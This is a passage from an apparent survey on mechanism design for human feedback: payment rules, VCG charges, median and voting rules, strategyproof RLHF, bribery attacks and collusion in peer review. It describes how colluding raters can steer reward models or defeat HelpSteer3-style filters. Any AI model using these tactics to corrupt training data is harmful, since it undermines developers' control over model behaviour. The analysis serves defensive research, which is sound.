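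The payments come from a linear program, as Jurca and Faltings's did. It looks for a rule under which honesty earns at least δ more than it costs and every other strategy loses at least δ, with no payment or fine larger than N. Each verifier's pay is an average over comparisons with the other n − 1. One hostile verifier can change what someone else expects to earn by at most 2N/(n − 1), so the incentives survive as long as the number of hostile verifiers is no more than

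(δ / 2N) × (n − 1).

In the running example, where effort costs 3 cents, the best such rule pays 56 cents for a match and charges a dollar for a mismatch. An honest rater gains 22 cents on average, and one who doesn't read loses 22 cents. The rule can therefore tolerate 10 hostile raters among 101. The same margin protects against errors in the designer's prior, because misjudging what honest verifiers will report by, say, 5 percentage points does no more damage than 5 percent of them turning hostile.

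Colluders who want to maximize their combined pay gain nothing under this rule if they are within the limit and do not share what they have seen, but they can profit if they share it. Zhao and colleagues show that this does not affect the incentives of verifiers outside the coalition, and leave the coalition's own profits as an open problem.

| Payment rule | Hostile share it tolerates | What the other raters can rely on |
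| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlated Agreement, as analysed by Liu and Wei | Below one half at best, below 40% in the example | Honesty is the best reply to other honest raters |
| Mutual information with a random peer | Below 7.5% in the running example | Honesty pays nearly as much as any other pattern |
| Mutual information estimated from separate batches | 1/900 | The same, with a shortfall that vanishes as items are added |
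| Payments by Zhao and colleagues | About 11% of the others in the running example | Honesty makes a profit and every other strategy a loss |

### Filtering and deterrence

None of these rules makes the hostile raters honest, and Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing those raters to future work. A designer with trusted ratings can use them to filter out bad reports and to deter people from submitting them, but these uses need different amounts of checking.

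In the example of the reliable fifth, the designer supplied 1,000 ratings, ignoring constants as before. If there are 10,000 items, she has rated 10 percent of them, and a $1 bonus for matching her rating, on top of a flat fee, is just enough to cover 3 cents of effort. With a million items and proportionally more raters, 1,000 ratings are still enough to find the reliable group. But they cover only one item in a thousand, so the bonus would have to be $100 to have the same effect.

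Filtering therefore looks much cheaper for a large project, but it works only while enough raters remain reliable. If a flat fee leads them all to stop reading, there is no reliable group to find.

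## Raters who want to steer the result

The payments in the earlier sections work on reporters who want money. A rater who wants a chatbot to favour a political party may not care about a few cents, and can gain by lying because the firm trains the chatbot on everyone's reports together. To keep such raters honest, the designer has to either combine the reports so that lying never gets a reporter a better result, or charge reporters for their influence.

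### Charging for influence

The best-known charge is the VCG payment, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each reporter states what every option is worth to them in dollars, and the designer picks the option with the highest total. Each reporter then pays the amount that everyone else lost because that reporter took part, which is zero if they did not change the decision.

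Suppose the options are versions A and B of a model. Outsiders value B at $10 in total, and two friends value A at $3 each. If everyone is honest, B wins by $10 to $6. If one friend claims that A is worth $11, A wins by $14 to $10. The others then lose $7, because they get A, worth $3 to them, instead of B, worth $10. The liar is charged for that loss, and so pays $7 for something worth $3. Changing the decision is worth the charge only if the reporter's true gain exceeds the others' loss, and in that case an honest report changes it too, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

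If both friends claim $11, A wins by 22 to 10. If either had stayed out, A would still have won by 11 to 10, so neither changed the decision and neither pays. Each gets $3 of value for free, and the outsiders lose $10. The friends need no side payments, and neither can gain by backing out, because the other's claim is enough for A to win. Members of a larger group can each exaggerate less. Eleven people who value A at one cent each would only have to claim a little over a dollar each.

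Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the VCG payment to language models. A provider adapts one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which is a function that scores every possible answer. The provider rescales the scores so that no group can gain weight by multiplying its own, and then trains the model that maximizes

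(sum over groups of size × average score) − penalty for departing from the original model.

Without charges, a group that gives every answer a positive score, but prefers some to others, can always gain by understating the score of its least favourite. With the VCG payment, each group does best by reporting its size and scores truthfully, and never pays more than the model is worth to it. For the usual penalties, any other charge that keeps each group honest differs from the VCG payment only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. If errors distort the recorded scores by up to ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its scores. Computing the charges exactly takes one extra training run per group.

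Sun and colleagues tested the rule on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One group wanted harmless answers and the other funny ones. When the first group overstated its size or exaggerated its preferences, it got a model it liked better, but its charge rose by more than the gain.

The guarantee covers each group acting alone, so the two friends' trick works here as well. Suppose a group of ten people wants answer B, and two groups of three want answer A. If both small groups claim to have 11 members, A wins. If the penalty for departing from the original model is small, the two groups pay almost nothing.

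### From charges to votes

Economists have known since the 1970s that coalitions can defeat VCG payments. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) separates two kinds of failure with an example in which ten people must decide on a shared project that costs $4 per person. Each person values the project at $0, $3 or $10.

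In one case, seven people value the project at $3 and three at $10. The total of $51 exceeds the cost of $40, so the project goes ahead and everyone pays $4. The seven lose a dollar each, and none of them can stop the project alone. If all seven claim to value it at nothing, the total drops to $30 and the designer cancels the project. The seven save $7 between them, and the other three miss out on a combined gain of $18.

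In the second case, three people value the project at $10, three at $3 and four at nothing. The total is $39, so the project does not go ahead. The four still pay $3 each, because without any one of them the other nine would have had enough to pay for a project of their own. If all ten claim to value it at nothing, the decision stays the same and nobody pays.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig then work out which rules avoid both failures, considering only a yes-or-no project and rules that treat everyone alike. Honesty must be best for each person, and no coalition may be able to help one member without hurting another, whatever people believe about each other. Coalitions cannot use side payments, and a coalition counts only if no subgroup would want to break its agreement.

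Under these conditions, everyone must pay the same amount, which can depend only on whether the project goes ahead. Suppose the project does not go ahead, and one person lowers their report to zero. The decision stays the same, so that person's payment must too, or they would have a reason to lie. If someone else's payment changed, the two could collude, since one could save the other money at no cost to themselves. So nobody's payment changes. Lowering the other reports to zero one at a time also leaves every payment unchanged, and people with identical reports pay the same. If the project does go ahead, a similar argument works by raising every report to the maximum.

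If everyone would pay the same price for the project, each person either gains or loses from it. If the decision depended on how much they gained or lost, the winners could all exaggerate their gains, or the losers their losses. The decision can therefore depend only on how many people gain, so the rule is a vote, though not necessarily by majority.

A vote does not measure how strongly people feel. If the project costs each person $4, the three people who value it at $10 vote for it and the other seven vote against, whether those seven value it at $3 or at nothing. The project is worth its cost if at least four of the seven value it at $3, but a vote at that price cannot show whether they do. The designer could charge everyone $1.10 if the project does not go ahead. People who value it at $3 would then vote for it, since they would rather lose $1 on the project than pay $1.10 without it,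 but the charge wastes money whenever the project does not go ahead.

If the designer knew exactly how people's values and beliefs were related, she could set payments that avoid these losses. Bierbrauer and Hellwig reject such payments because they depend too heavily on beliefs that a designer cannot be expected to know. They also think voting would probably stop being safe if colluders could pay each other, although they expect this to matter less in large groups, where each member would rather let others pay.

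### Medians on one scale and on two

Many decisions about a model are matters of degree, such as how cautious its answers should be. Suppose five raters want caution set at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each is less happy the further the result is from their ideal. If the designer uses the average, 5.4, the rater at 8 can raise it to 5.8 by reporting 10. The median would stay at 5 after the same false report.

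Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median is group-strategyproof on a single scale. The reasoning is the same as for the median scoring rule of Freeman and colleagues. When the median is 5, only the raters at 8 and 9 want a slightly higher result, and they cannot push the median up because they already report numbers above it. For the same reason, the raters at 2 and 3 cannot push it down.

Side payments undo this protection, as they do with the scoring rule. If each point of distance costs a rater a dollar, the raters at 8 and 9 can each pay the middle rater $2 to report 8, which leaves all three a dollar better off.

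Moulin's result also requires each rater to have one ideal point and to like results less the further they are from it in either direction. If raters may rank the options in any order, a weaker protection is still possible. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) considers only obvious manipulations, roughly those that improve the best or the worst result a coalition could get. With four or more options, a designer can choose a median rule that resists obvious manipulation by coalitions of any given size below half the raters. With three options, the limit is two thirds.

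With two scales, the natural extension is to take the median on each separately. Suppose three raters have ideals of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where the first number might be humour and the second formality. Both medians are 0, so the result is (0, 0), a distance of 1 from the first two raters' ideals. If those two both report (0.5, 0.5), the result moves to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from each of their ideals. For each of them, the result gets half a point worse on a trait that was already right and half a point better on one that was a full point off, and the improvement has the larger effect on straight-line distance.

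No rater could have gained by lying alone, so the rule is strategyproof but not group-strategyproof, as *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes in its review of earlier work. Choosing a different rule does not help much. As *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) recounts, any strategyproof rule in two dimensions that treats raters alike and follows them when they all agree must take a median on each of two axes, though the designer can choose the axes and add some fixed reports.

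Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018), in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, prove that giving up equal treatment of raters leads to dictatorship. If distance is measured in a straight line, any group-strategyproof rule that follows unanimous raters and involves no chance lets one fixed rater decide everything. Rules that use chance do little better if shifting everyone's ideals shifts the result by the same amount. They must choose a point on the line between two fixed raters' ideals, so with n raters the total distance from everyone's ideals can be at least n/2 − 1 times the minimum, or 49 times for 100 raters.

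The two raters in the example have to trust each other. If the second reports (0.5, 0.5) as agreed and the first goes back to an honest (1, 0), the result is (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from the first rater's ideal but 1.12 from the second's. Bierbrauer and Hellwig cite work by Bezalel Peleg and Peter Sudhölter showing that median rules on several scales resist coalitions if members will break any agreement they would gain by breaking.

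### Training on strategic labels

Raters who compare chatbot answers report which answer they prefer, not a point on a scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to these choices and trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that fitting the reward model to everyone's pooled choices, without recording who made them, amounts to a Borda count, in which an answer earns a point each time a rater prefers it to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites this result as a reason to treat collecting labels as mechanism design.

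Suppose three raters rank the answers X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, X, Z. X gets 8 points and Y gets 7. If one of the two who prefer Y pretends to like X least, X and Y tie at 7. If both do, Y wins 7 to 6.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the problem without any payments. There are k raters, and each compares n pairs of answers. A list of d numbers describes the traits of each answer, and a rater's reward for it is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are the rater's private preferences. Raters choose the better answer more often, but not always:

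probability of choosing the first answer = e^(its reward) / (e^(its reward) + e^(the other's reward)).

An answer that is one point better wins 73 percent of the time. Each rater wants the trained model to maximize their own reward, while the designer wants to maximize the average reward over all raters. A dishonest rater chooses answers as if they had different weights.

Existing methods fail even against one dishonest rater. Suppose answer a has traits (0.5, 0.5) and answer b has (0.75, 0). Rater 1 values only the first trait, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 values only the second, with weights (0, 1). A method that maximizes the average reward chooses a, which gives each rater 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second trait, with weights (1, −1), the method chooses b. Rater 1 then gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets 0. Methods that maximize the reward of the worst-off rater have the same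 weakness.

A single rater who lies can destroy nearly all the value that raters would get from the best answer. Suppose everyone except one rater loves answer a and gets nothing from answer b, while the last rater gets a tiny benefit from b. Answer b also has a trait that nobody cares about, such as a lot of bullet points. If the last rater claims to love bullet points, b can win.

Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters, however much data it has. They treat each answer as a candidate in an election and use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that any strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners and no element of chance is a dictatorship.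 Suppose the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to anyone else, while the second choice is worth almost 1 to the dictator and 1 to everyone else. The favourite wins, and the average reward is about 1/k instead of nearly 1. With 100 raters, that is about 1 percent of what was possible. A similar argument covers methods that use chance.

### The pessimistic median

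To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use a median:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from their choices.
2. Around each estimate, draw the set of weights that the data leave plausible.
3. Pick one list of weights from each rater's set and take the median for each trait. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
4. Score each possible model by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

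The main assumption is that the designer can set each trait independently. The designer then gets the best model by maximizing every trait with a positive median weight and minimizing every trait with a negative one. With perfect estimates, the rule is therefore a majority vote on each trait, and it is exactly strategyproof. Exaggerating a weight has no effect because only its sign counts, and reversing the sign can only move the result against the rater's own preference.

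Real estimates are uncertain, so a rater can sometimes gain by exaggerating to make the sign of a weight clearer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from any lie is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κ is small when the rater's comparisons reveal their preferences about every model that training could produce. The comparisons need to cover bad models as well as good ones, because a lie could lead training to produce a bad one. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit.

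If every rater is honest, the bound on the loss in average reward has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as √(d/k), where k is the number of raters. The second grows as k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons from each rater, so if the number of raters doubles, each needs to make about four times as many comparisons to keep this part constant.

The first part relies on the median being close to the average when there are many raters, which isn't always true. Suppose 60 percent of raters slightly dislike humour, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 percent love it, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so the best model is as funny as possible. The median is −0.1, so the rule removes all the humour, however many raters there are. As in Bierbrauer and Hellwig's votes, the rule ignores how strongly people feel. The bound holds if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average,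 but the theorem does not state that condition.

A designer can't always adjust traits independently either, since a more detailed answer is usually also longer. Suppose the model can give only answer a or answer b from the earlier example, and three raters have weights (1, 0.4), (0.3, 1) and (0.5, 0). The median weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so a wins by 0.45 to 0.375. The first rater prefers b and can get it by reporting a weight of 0 for the second trait. The second median then falls to 0, and b wins by 0.375 to 0.25.

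All of these guarantees concern one rater who lies while everyone else's data stay fixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove nothing about coalitions, and two raters can defeat the rule even with perfect estimates and independent traits. Suppose three raters have these weights:

| | Caution | Humour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Rater 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | −3 | −3 |

A rater gets the number shown if the model has a lot of the trait, and loses that number if it has little. Two of the three raters oppose each trait, so honest reports produce a model with little of either. Raters 1 and 2 then get −2 each, and rater 3 gets 6. Raters 1 and 2 can instead agree to support both traits, each trading a vote on the trait they care less about for the other's vote on the trait they care more about. They then get 2 each, rater 3 gets −6, and the average reward falls from 0.67 to −0.67.

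### Letting a random rater decide

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a larger family of strategyproof rules by voting on each prompt instead of each trait. They also assume that preferences are weighted sums of known traits, but take those preferences as given rather than estimating them from noisy choices. The designer counts how many people prefer each answer to a prompt, not how strongly they prefer it. More votes for an answer can never make the model less likely to give it.

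One such rule is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each prompt and gives the answer that person prefers. A single model that varies its answers can match the rule's average effect on everyone, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer does not need a separate model for each person.

Standard RLHF comes close to this rule. If the training prompts are typical of the prompts the model will later receive, training has the same effect on average as picking a random rater for each prompt and copying their choice. Raters who always choose the answer they prefer have no room to exaggerate, so the method is strategyproof when all raters do this. This is consistent with the Borda example because the model there always gave the highest-scoring answer, while here it varies its answers in line with the votes.

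Real raters are less consistent, so they can shift the result by lying. Suppose one rater chooses the left answer 60 percent of the time and another chooses it 20 percent of the time. A model trained on both gives the left answer 40 percent of the time. If the first rater lies by always choosing left, the model gives that answer 60 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a limit on how far standard RLHF departs from the strategyproof rule when choices are noisy.

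Random dictatorship can also do very badly when a few people feel strongly and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove no limit exists on how far it can fall short of the best average result. The loss was moderate in their four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (the last with data from 2,387 people).

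Their definition of strategyproofness also applies to only one person at a time. They show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite result from a menu set by the other people's reports. Members of a coalition can therefore gain by improving each other's menus.

For example, suppose the columns in the table of three raters now stand for two prompts, and a positive number means that the rater prefers the left answer. Under random dictatorship with equal chances, raters 1 and 2 each expect a reward of −0.67 if everyone is honest, and 0.67 if they both ask for the left answer every time. Their deal lowers rater 3's expected reward from 2 to −2. But if rater 1 secretly goes back to honest answers, rater 1 expects 1.33 and rater 2 expects −1.33, which is worse for rater 2 than having no deal.

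## What holds a collusive agreement together

Raters 1 and 2 profit from trading votes only if both keep their word, and many coalitions in earlier sections depend on similar promises. Their members also have to find each other and sometimes believe what the others say about their signals. These difficulties give the designer some protection, and economists have worked out how much.

### Bets on what other people will report

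Suppose a company sells a service to two customers, each equally likely to value it at $10 or $4. Their values match 80 percent of the time, like the signals in the running example. The company asks each customer what the service is worth to them and charges that amount, so a customer who values it at $10 saves $6 by claiming $4.

Crémer and McLean (1988) showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* that an auctioneer can remove this kind of advantage by using what bidders know about each other. In the example, the company can add a bet. Anyone who claims the low value pays an extra $8 if the other customer claims the high value, and gets $2 back if the other customer also claims the low value. An honest low-value customer expects to break even on the bet, since 0.2 × 8 = 0.8 × 2. A high-value customer who lies expects to lose 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = $6,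 which cancels the saving. The company therefore collects, on average, the full value of the service from both kinds of customer.

The bets grow as the values become less closely related. If the values matched only 55 percent of the time, the customer would have to risk $33 to win $27. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) recounts an earlier proof that the method fails when people dislike risk or cannot be made to pay large sums. The method also needs customers with different values to hold different beliefs about each other, because otherwise no bet can separate them. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that the result therefore depends on which common priors the designer considers possible.

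The bets also give customers a strong reason to collude. If both always claim $4, each wins $2 on the bet and gets the service for $2, whereas honest customers pay $7 on average.

### A side contract that must itself be truthful

Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, ask what colluders can achieve when they cannot prove their values to each other. In their model, two people privately learn whether they value a public project highly. The government then proposes a rule for choosing the project's size and taxing them, and each decides whether to take part. After that, an organiser offers a side contract that sets what the two will report and what they will pay each other. If either refuses, they report independently.

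The organiser can enforce the contract but does not know the members' values, so members can lie to the organiser just as they can lie to the government. A member with a high value may claim a low one to get better terms. To prevent this, the organiser has to leave that member enough of the gain to make honesty worthwhile, and some plans don't produce a large enough gain to do this.

How much this helps the government depends on how closely the values are related:

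- If they are unrelated, the government can choose a rule under which collusion costs it nothing.
- If they are weakly related, it has to let people with high values keep some of their gain, and it builds a smaller project than it would without collusion. The colluders' private information gives it little protection here.
- If they almost always match, the government can cancel the project whenever the two reports differ. This rarely happens to honest people, and it disrupts collusion at almost no cost. If the colluders could verify each other's values, the government would instead have to ignore much of what they report.

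In the service example, the customers' private information does not protect the company, because the plan "always claim $4" does not depend on what they know. The same is true of raters who always say "left" or copy a coin toss. Mistrust inside a coalition protects the designer only when the coalition's plan depends on its members' signals.

### When collusion costs the designer nothing

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) extends the favourable result to many more settings by fixing the designer's payoff in advance. In its example, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, whose costs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder does the job for the price the other bid, which averages 67 cents. If the suppliers collude, the one with the higher cost bids $1, and the buyer pays $1.

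Under Che and Kim's rule, the buyer always pays 67 cents to the higher bidder, who must hire the lower bidder at the price that bidder asked. If the suppliers' costs are 20 and 80 cents, they bid 57 and 77 cents. The higher-cost supplier receives 67 cents, passes on 57 and keeps 10, while the lower-cost supplier earns 37 cents after costs. No agreement between the suppliers can change what the buyer pays. They could increase their combined profit only by giving the job to the supplier with the lower cost, and the auction already does that.

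Che and Kim prove that this method works in general when people's private information is unrelated. When it is related, the method generally fails with two people but works with three or more, although a group of three must include at least one person whose information can take more than two values. A larger group gives the designer more payments to adjust. With two people who each have two possible values, the designer has 8 payments to set and 12 conditions to meet. Adding a third person with three possible values brings this to 36 payments and 29 conditions.

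If only some people collude, they may also profit at the expense of the rest. Che and Kim show that the designer can prevent this when each person's information is unrelated to the others', if the designer can identify two members of the coalition and can give everyone outside it a reason to be honest whatever the others report. The problem remains open when people's information is related.

| | When the coalition forms | Who knows what |
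| --- | --- | --- |
| Crémer and McLean | Never | People know their own values, and the designer knows how values are related |
| Laffont and Martimort | After both people agree to take part | The same, and the organiser knows no more than the designer |
| Che and Kim | After everyone agrees to take part | The same, but the designer need not know who leads the coalition or whom it favours |

The timing of collusion matters a great deal. If Che and Kim's suppliers can collude before signing up, they can both refuse whenever their costs exceed 67 cents. Suppliers must also be willing and able to bear the risk shifted to them from the buyer.

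Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee protects the designer's payoff but does not ensure that the reports are true. In Che and Kim's model, that payoff depends only on the decision and the payments, so the designer can pass every gain and loss on to the coalition. A firm that buys ratings benefits from their accuracy, which it cannot measure, so it cannot make colluding raters bear the losses from false ratings.

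### A bribe that the briber never pays

An outsider can also organise collusion among people who never speak to each other. SchellingCoin, a proposed scheme for reporting facts to a blockchain, rewards everyone who votes with the majority. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a way to corrupt it, which he credits to Andrew Miller. Suppose the reward P is $1. The briber promises to pay $1.01 to anyone who votes for a chosen false answer, but only if that answer loses.

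| | You vote for the truth | You vote for the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth wins | $1.00 | $1.01 |
| The false answer wins | $0 | $1.00 |

A voter earns more by giving the false answer, whichever answer wins, except that a voter whose single vote would decide the result gets a dollar either way. If everyone reasons like this, the false answer wins, the scheme pays the voters, and the briber owes nothing. With 101 voters, the briber would need at most $50.50, enough to compensate 50 losing voters, and would get all of it back if the attack succeeds.

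Voters have to believe the briber's promise to pay. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money, makes that promise believable by locking up the funds in advance. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) describes a contract that also takes deposits from recruits, set high enough that none of them gains by disobeying. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents three working bribery contracts for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They can exchange the bribe for cryptographic proof that the recipient did what the briber wanted, so neither side has to trust the other.

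Having many small voters gives little protection against bribery. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, shows that bribing many small participants can be cheap, because each barely affects whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the harm if it does.

A scheme whose only input is votes also cannot automatically punish the bribed ones. The Ethereum Foundation's *subjectivity exploitability tradeoff* (2015) gives the example of a vote that San Francisco's temperature is 4,000,000,000°C. No cryptographic test can distinguish people who voted that way because of a bribe from people who did so because it really was that hot.

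Voters could instead make the briber pay. If 51 of the 101 vote for the truth and 50 for the false answer, the truth wins and the briber loses $50.50. No voter gains by switching alone, but the voters need some way to decide who votes which way.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* considers rival bribes as another possible defence. Suppose someone promises truthful voters $1.02 if the truth loses. Each voter then does best by voting for whichever answer will lose, so neither answer is always the better vote. The briber whose side loses has to pay, so this defence works only if someone is willing to risk money for the truth.

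Secret voting deters bribery more directly, because if voters can't prove how they voted, the briber can't pay only the people who helped. Spot checks against trusted answers also help, because a bribed voter would then lose money even when the false answer won, and the briber would have to cover that loss.

### Reviewers who trade favours

Scientific peer review is a documented case of experts trying to collude. At large computer science conferences, authors also review each other's papers. Reviewers bid for papers they want to read, and software assigns them using the bids and the similarity between each paper and the reviewer's own work. In 2021, Michael Littman described collusion rings of researchers who knew each other. Strangers now recruit each other openly. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, September 2026) reports posts on WhatsApp, Telegram and X in which reviewers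 offer to bid on each other's papers and exchange high scores. The posts don't show how often reviewers carry out these agreements.

Xing and Brian first show that two strangers who deal only once should never cooperate. Suppose you have been assigned your partner's paper. An inflated review takes effort and might get you caught, and it won't raise your own paper's score, which depends on your partner's review. So you gain nothing by keeping your promise to write one, however much you want your paper accepted. Your partner can work this out too, so neither of you has a reason to bid on the other's paper.

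Repeated conferences can change this, because a reviewer who breaks a promise may lose a useful partner. In the model, cooperation pays if

δ ≥ (dπ + e)/b + c/(ρb).

Here δ is the weight a reviewer puts on the next conference, which is lower if the partnership may end before then. An inflated review is worth b to the author who receives it and takes extra effort e. The venue detects it with probability d and imposes a penalty of π. The loss from using up a bid is c, and a bid leads to the desired assignment with probability ρ.

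Suppose b = 1, dπ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5. If writing a convincing review by hand takes effort of 0.4, reviewers can sustain collusion only if δ is at least 0.6. If a language model reduces that effort to 0.08, the threshold falls to 0.28. When Xing and Brian reduced effort by the same amount in a simulated population, the share that could sustain collusion rose from 68 to 92 percent.

The formula understates how patient colluders must be to sustain a real partnership. It assumes that a partner who stops bidding is dropped after one missed assignment, but that loyal partners, who also miss assignments by bad luck, are never dropped.

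Strangers also risk being reported when they reveal which paper is theirs. If someone who is reported loses L and a genuine partnership is worth W, revealing is worthwhile only if the other person is genuine with probability at least L/(W + L). With L = 4 and W = 3, that threshold is 57 percent. Doubling L to 8 raises the threshold to 73 percent, and doubling it again to 16 raises the threshold to 84 percent, so harsher penalties have less and less effect.

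Under the model's baseline assumptions, detection deters collusion only if the venue catches at least 11.3 percent of inflated reviews. In the simulation, 7.9 percent was enough, because colluders competed for the same assignments and larger networks were easier to notice. Raising the detection rate from 2 to 4 percent would not break up the partnerships in the model.

### Random assignment and detection

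In 2020, Steven Jecmen and colleagues proposed limiting the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper. This lowers the chance that a collusive bid succeeds, and Xing and Brian point out that it also stops colluders from monitoring each other. Because bids are private, a colluding author whose partner didn't get the paper can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid.

Suppose colluders drop a partner who misses k assignments in a row, but want at most a 10 percent chance of dropping a partner who bid as agreed and was unlucky. In the simulation, the most sophisticated bidders get the paper they want 67.3 percent of the time, so k must be at least 3. It can be at most 5, because a larger k would let a partner gain by not bidding. Random assignment cuts the bidders' success rate to 31.1 percent, which raises the minimum k to 7. Since only k up to 5 deters cheating,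 no k meets both requirements. Under random assignment, honest reviewers' papers still match their expertise 96.8 percent as well as before.

Forbidding two reviewers from judging each other's papers was much less effective. It reduced the success rate of simple pairs from 31.2 to 25.7 percent, and a ring of three can avoid the ban.

In a simulated conference with 6,000 papers, a deal between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0 to 28.2 percent. The conference was simulated because no venue releases its bidding data. When 5 percent of reviewers used the most sophisticated strategy, they pushed out 70 honest papers. The papers that replaced them were almost as good, so the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, and a conference that monitored only that average would not notice the collusion.

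Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues proposed finding rings by their effect on results in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (August 2026). Like the VCG payment, their method compares the outcome with and without a group. It removes the group's reviews and measures whether fewer of the members' papers are accepted and whether competitors' scores rise. It also checks whether reviewers disagree unusually strongly about the members' papers. It runs the same tests on random groups of the same size to estimate how large these effects would be by chance. To find suspect groups, the method clusters reviewers by research interests and institution, then adds or removes people one at a time.

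Rabinovitz and colleagues planted artificial rings in data from ICLR 2021, a machine learning conference with 2,594 submissions, and combined the groups that the three tests identified into three lists. The list of everyone flagged by any test included about 80 percent of the colluders, and about 55 percent of the people on it were colluders. The list of people flagged by at least two tests was over 90 percent accurate for larger rings, but included only about 20 percent of the colluders. The list of people flagged by all three tests was less useful, because it had fewer than 15 names regardless of ring size and its accuracy varied widely.

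The broad list contains about 150 people even when the ring is small, so for a ring of 30, at least four in five people on the list must be innocent. The list of people flagged by at least two tests became consistently significant only for rings of about 120. In Xing and Brian's simulation, however, members gained most in rings of four. The search is therefore poorly suited to the small deals that strangers advertise. It also fails if colluders become a majority of reviewers, because their scores then look normal.

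### Making agreements harder to keep

Random matching works best when reporters don't learn whom they will face. Under the one-dollar matching rule in the running example, a colluder who always says "left" earns a dollar against another colluder and 50 cents against an honest rater, compared with 80 cents when everyone is honest. If colluders can't tell when they face each other, they gain only if more than 60 percent of their possible partners are colluding. If they can tell, even two colluders can gain by saying "left" when matched with each other and reporting honestly otherwise.

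Anonymity makes promises harder to check. Xing and Brian assume that authors can see whether an assigned partner kept the deal, but many conferences hide reviewers' names from authors. A partner who wrote an honest review could then claim not to have received the paper. Colluders can get around this by agreeing on a phrase to include in the review, so secrecy works better for ratings, where a report is a single click that nobody else sees. If anonymity also hides people's identities from the designer, one person can open many accounts.

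Rewards for defectors make it risky to propose collusion to a stranger. In the model, a recruit reports the recruiter if the reward exceeds the value of the partnership. But if the reward also exceeds the penalty, two friends can stage a deal, have one report the other, and split what is left of the reward after paying the penalty.

A rater who breaks a collusive agreement has less to lose when the relationship between colluders is short. A designer can shorten these relationships by reshuffling raters after every task, but raters in the same chat group can still remember who broke a promise. Venues can also monitor public recruitment channels, which makes it harder to advertise for colluders before anyone has placed a bid.

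The p + epsilon bribe avoids most of these obstacles because the voters do not need to meet, trust each other or deal with each other again. The briber must still make the offer public, as *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) notes, and be able to see how people voted.

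## Collecting training feedback from human raters

Recent accounts of labelling projects describe flat pay, several raters per item, and filters, but hardly any of the payment rules from the earlier sections. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger projects, which collected more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers for the chipmaker NVIDIA from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and the company Translated supplied raters for other languages. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts and experience as a software engineer for coding prompts.

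Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. They gave a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained it in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that were closest together, dropped the pair if those differed by more than 2, and otherwise took the rounded average. The remaining scores agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect), partly because the filter removed the disagreements.

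The filter works well against one careless rater, but three of five raters can defeat it by agreeing to submit the same score. Their scores are always the closest together, so the filter keeps them and discards any honest scores that differ. Two colluders can be enough when the honest raters disagree. For example, if the honest scores are −3, −1 and 1 and both colluders submit 2, the closest three are 1, 2 and 2, and the second answer wins clearly. If only three people judge a pair, any one of them can get it thrown out by submitting an extreme score.

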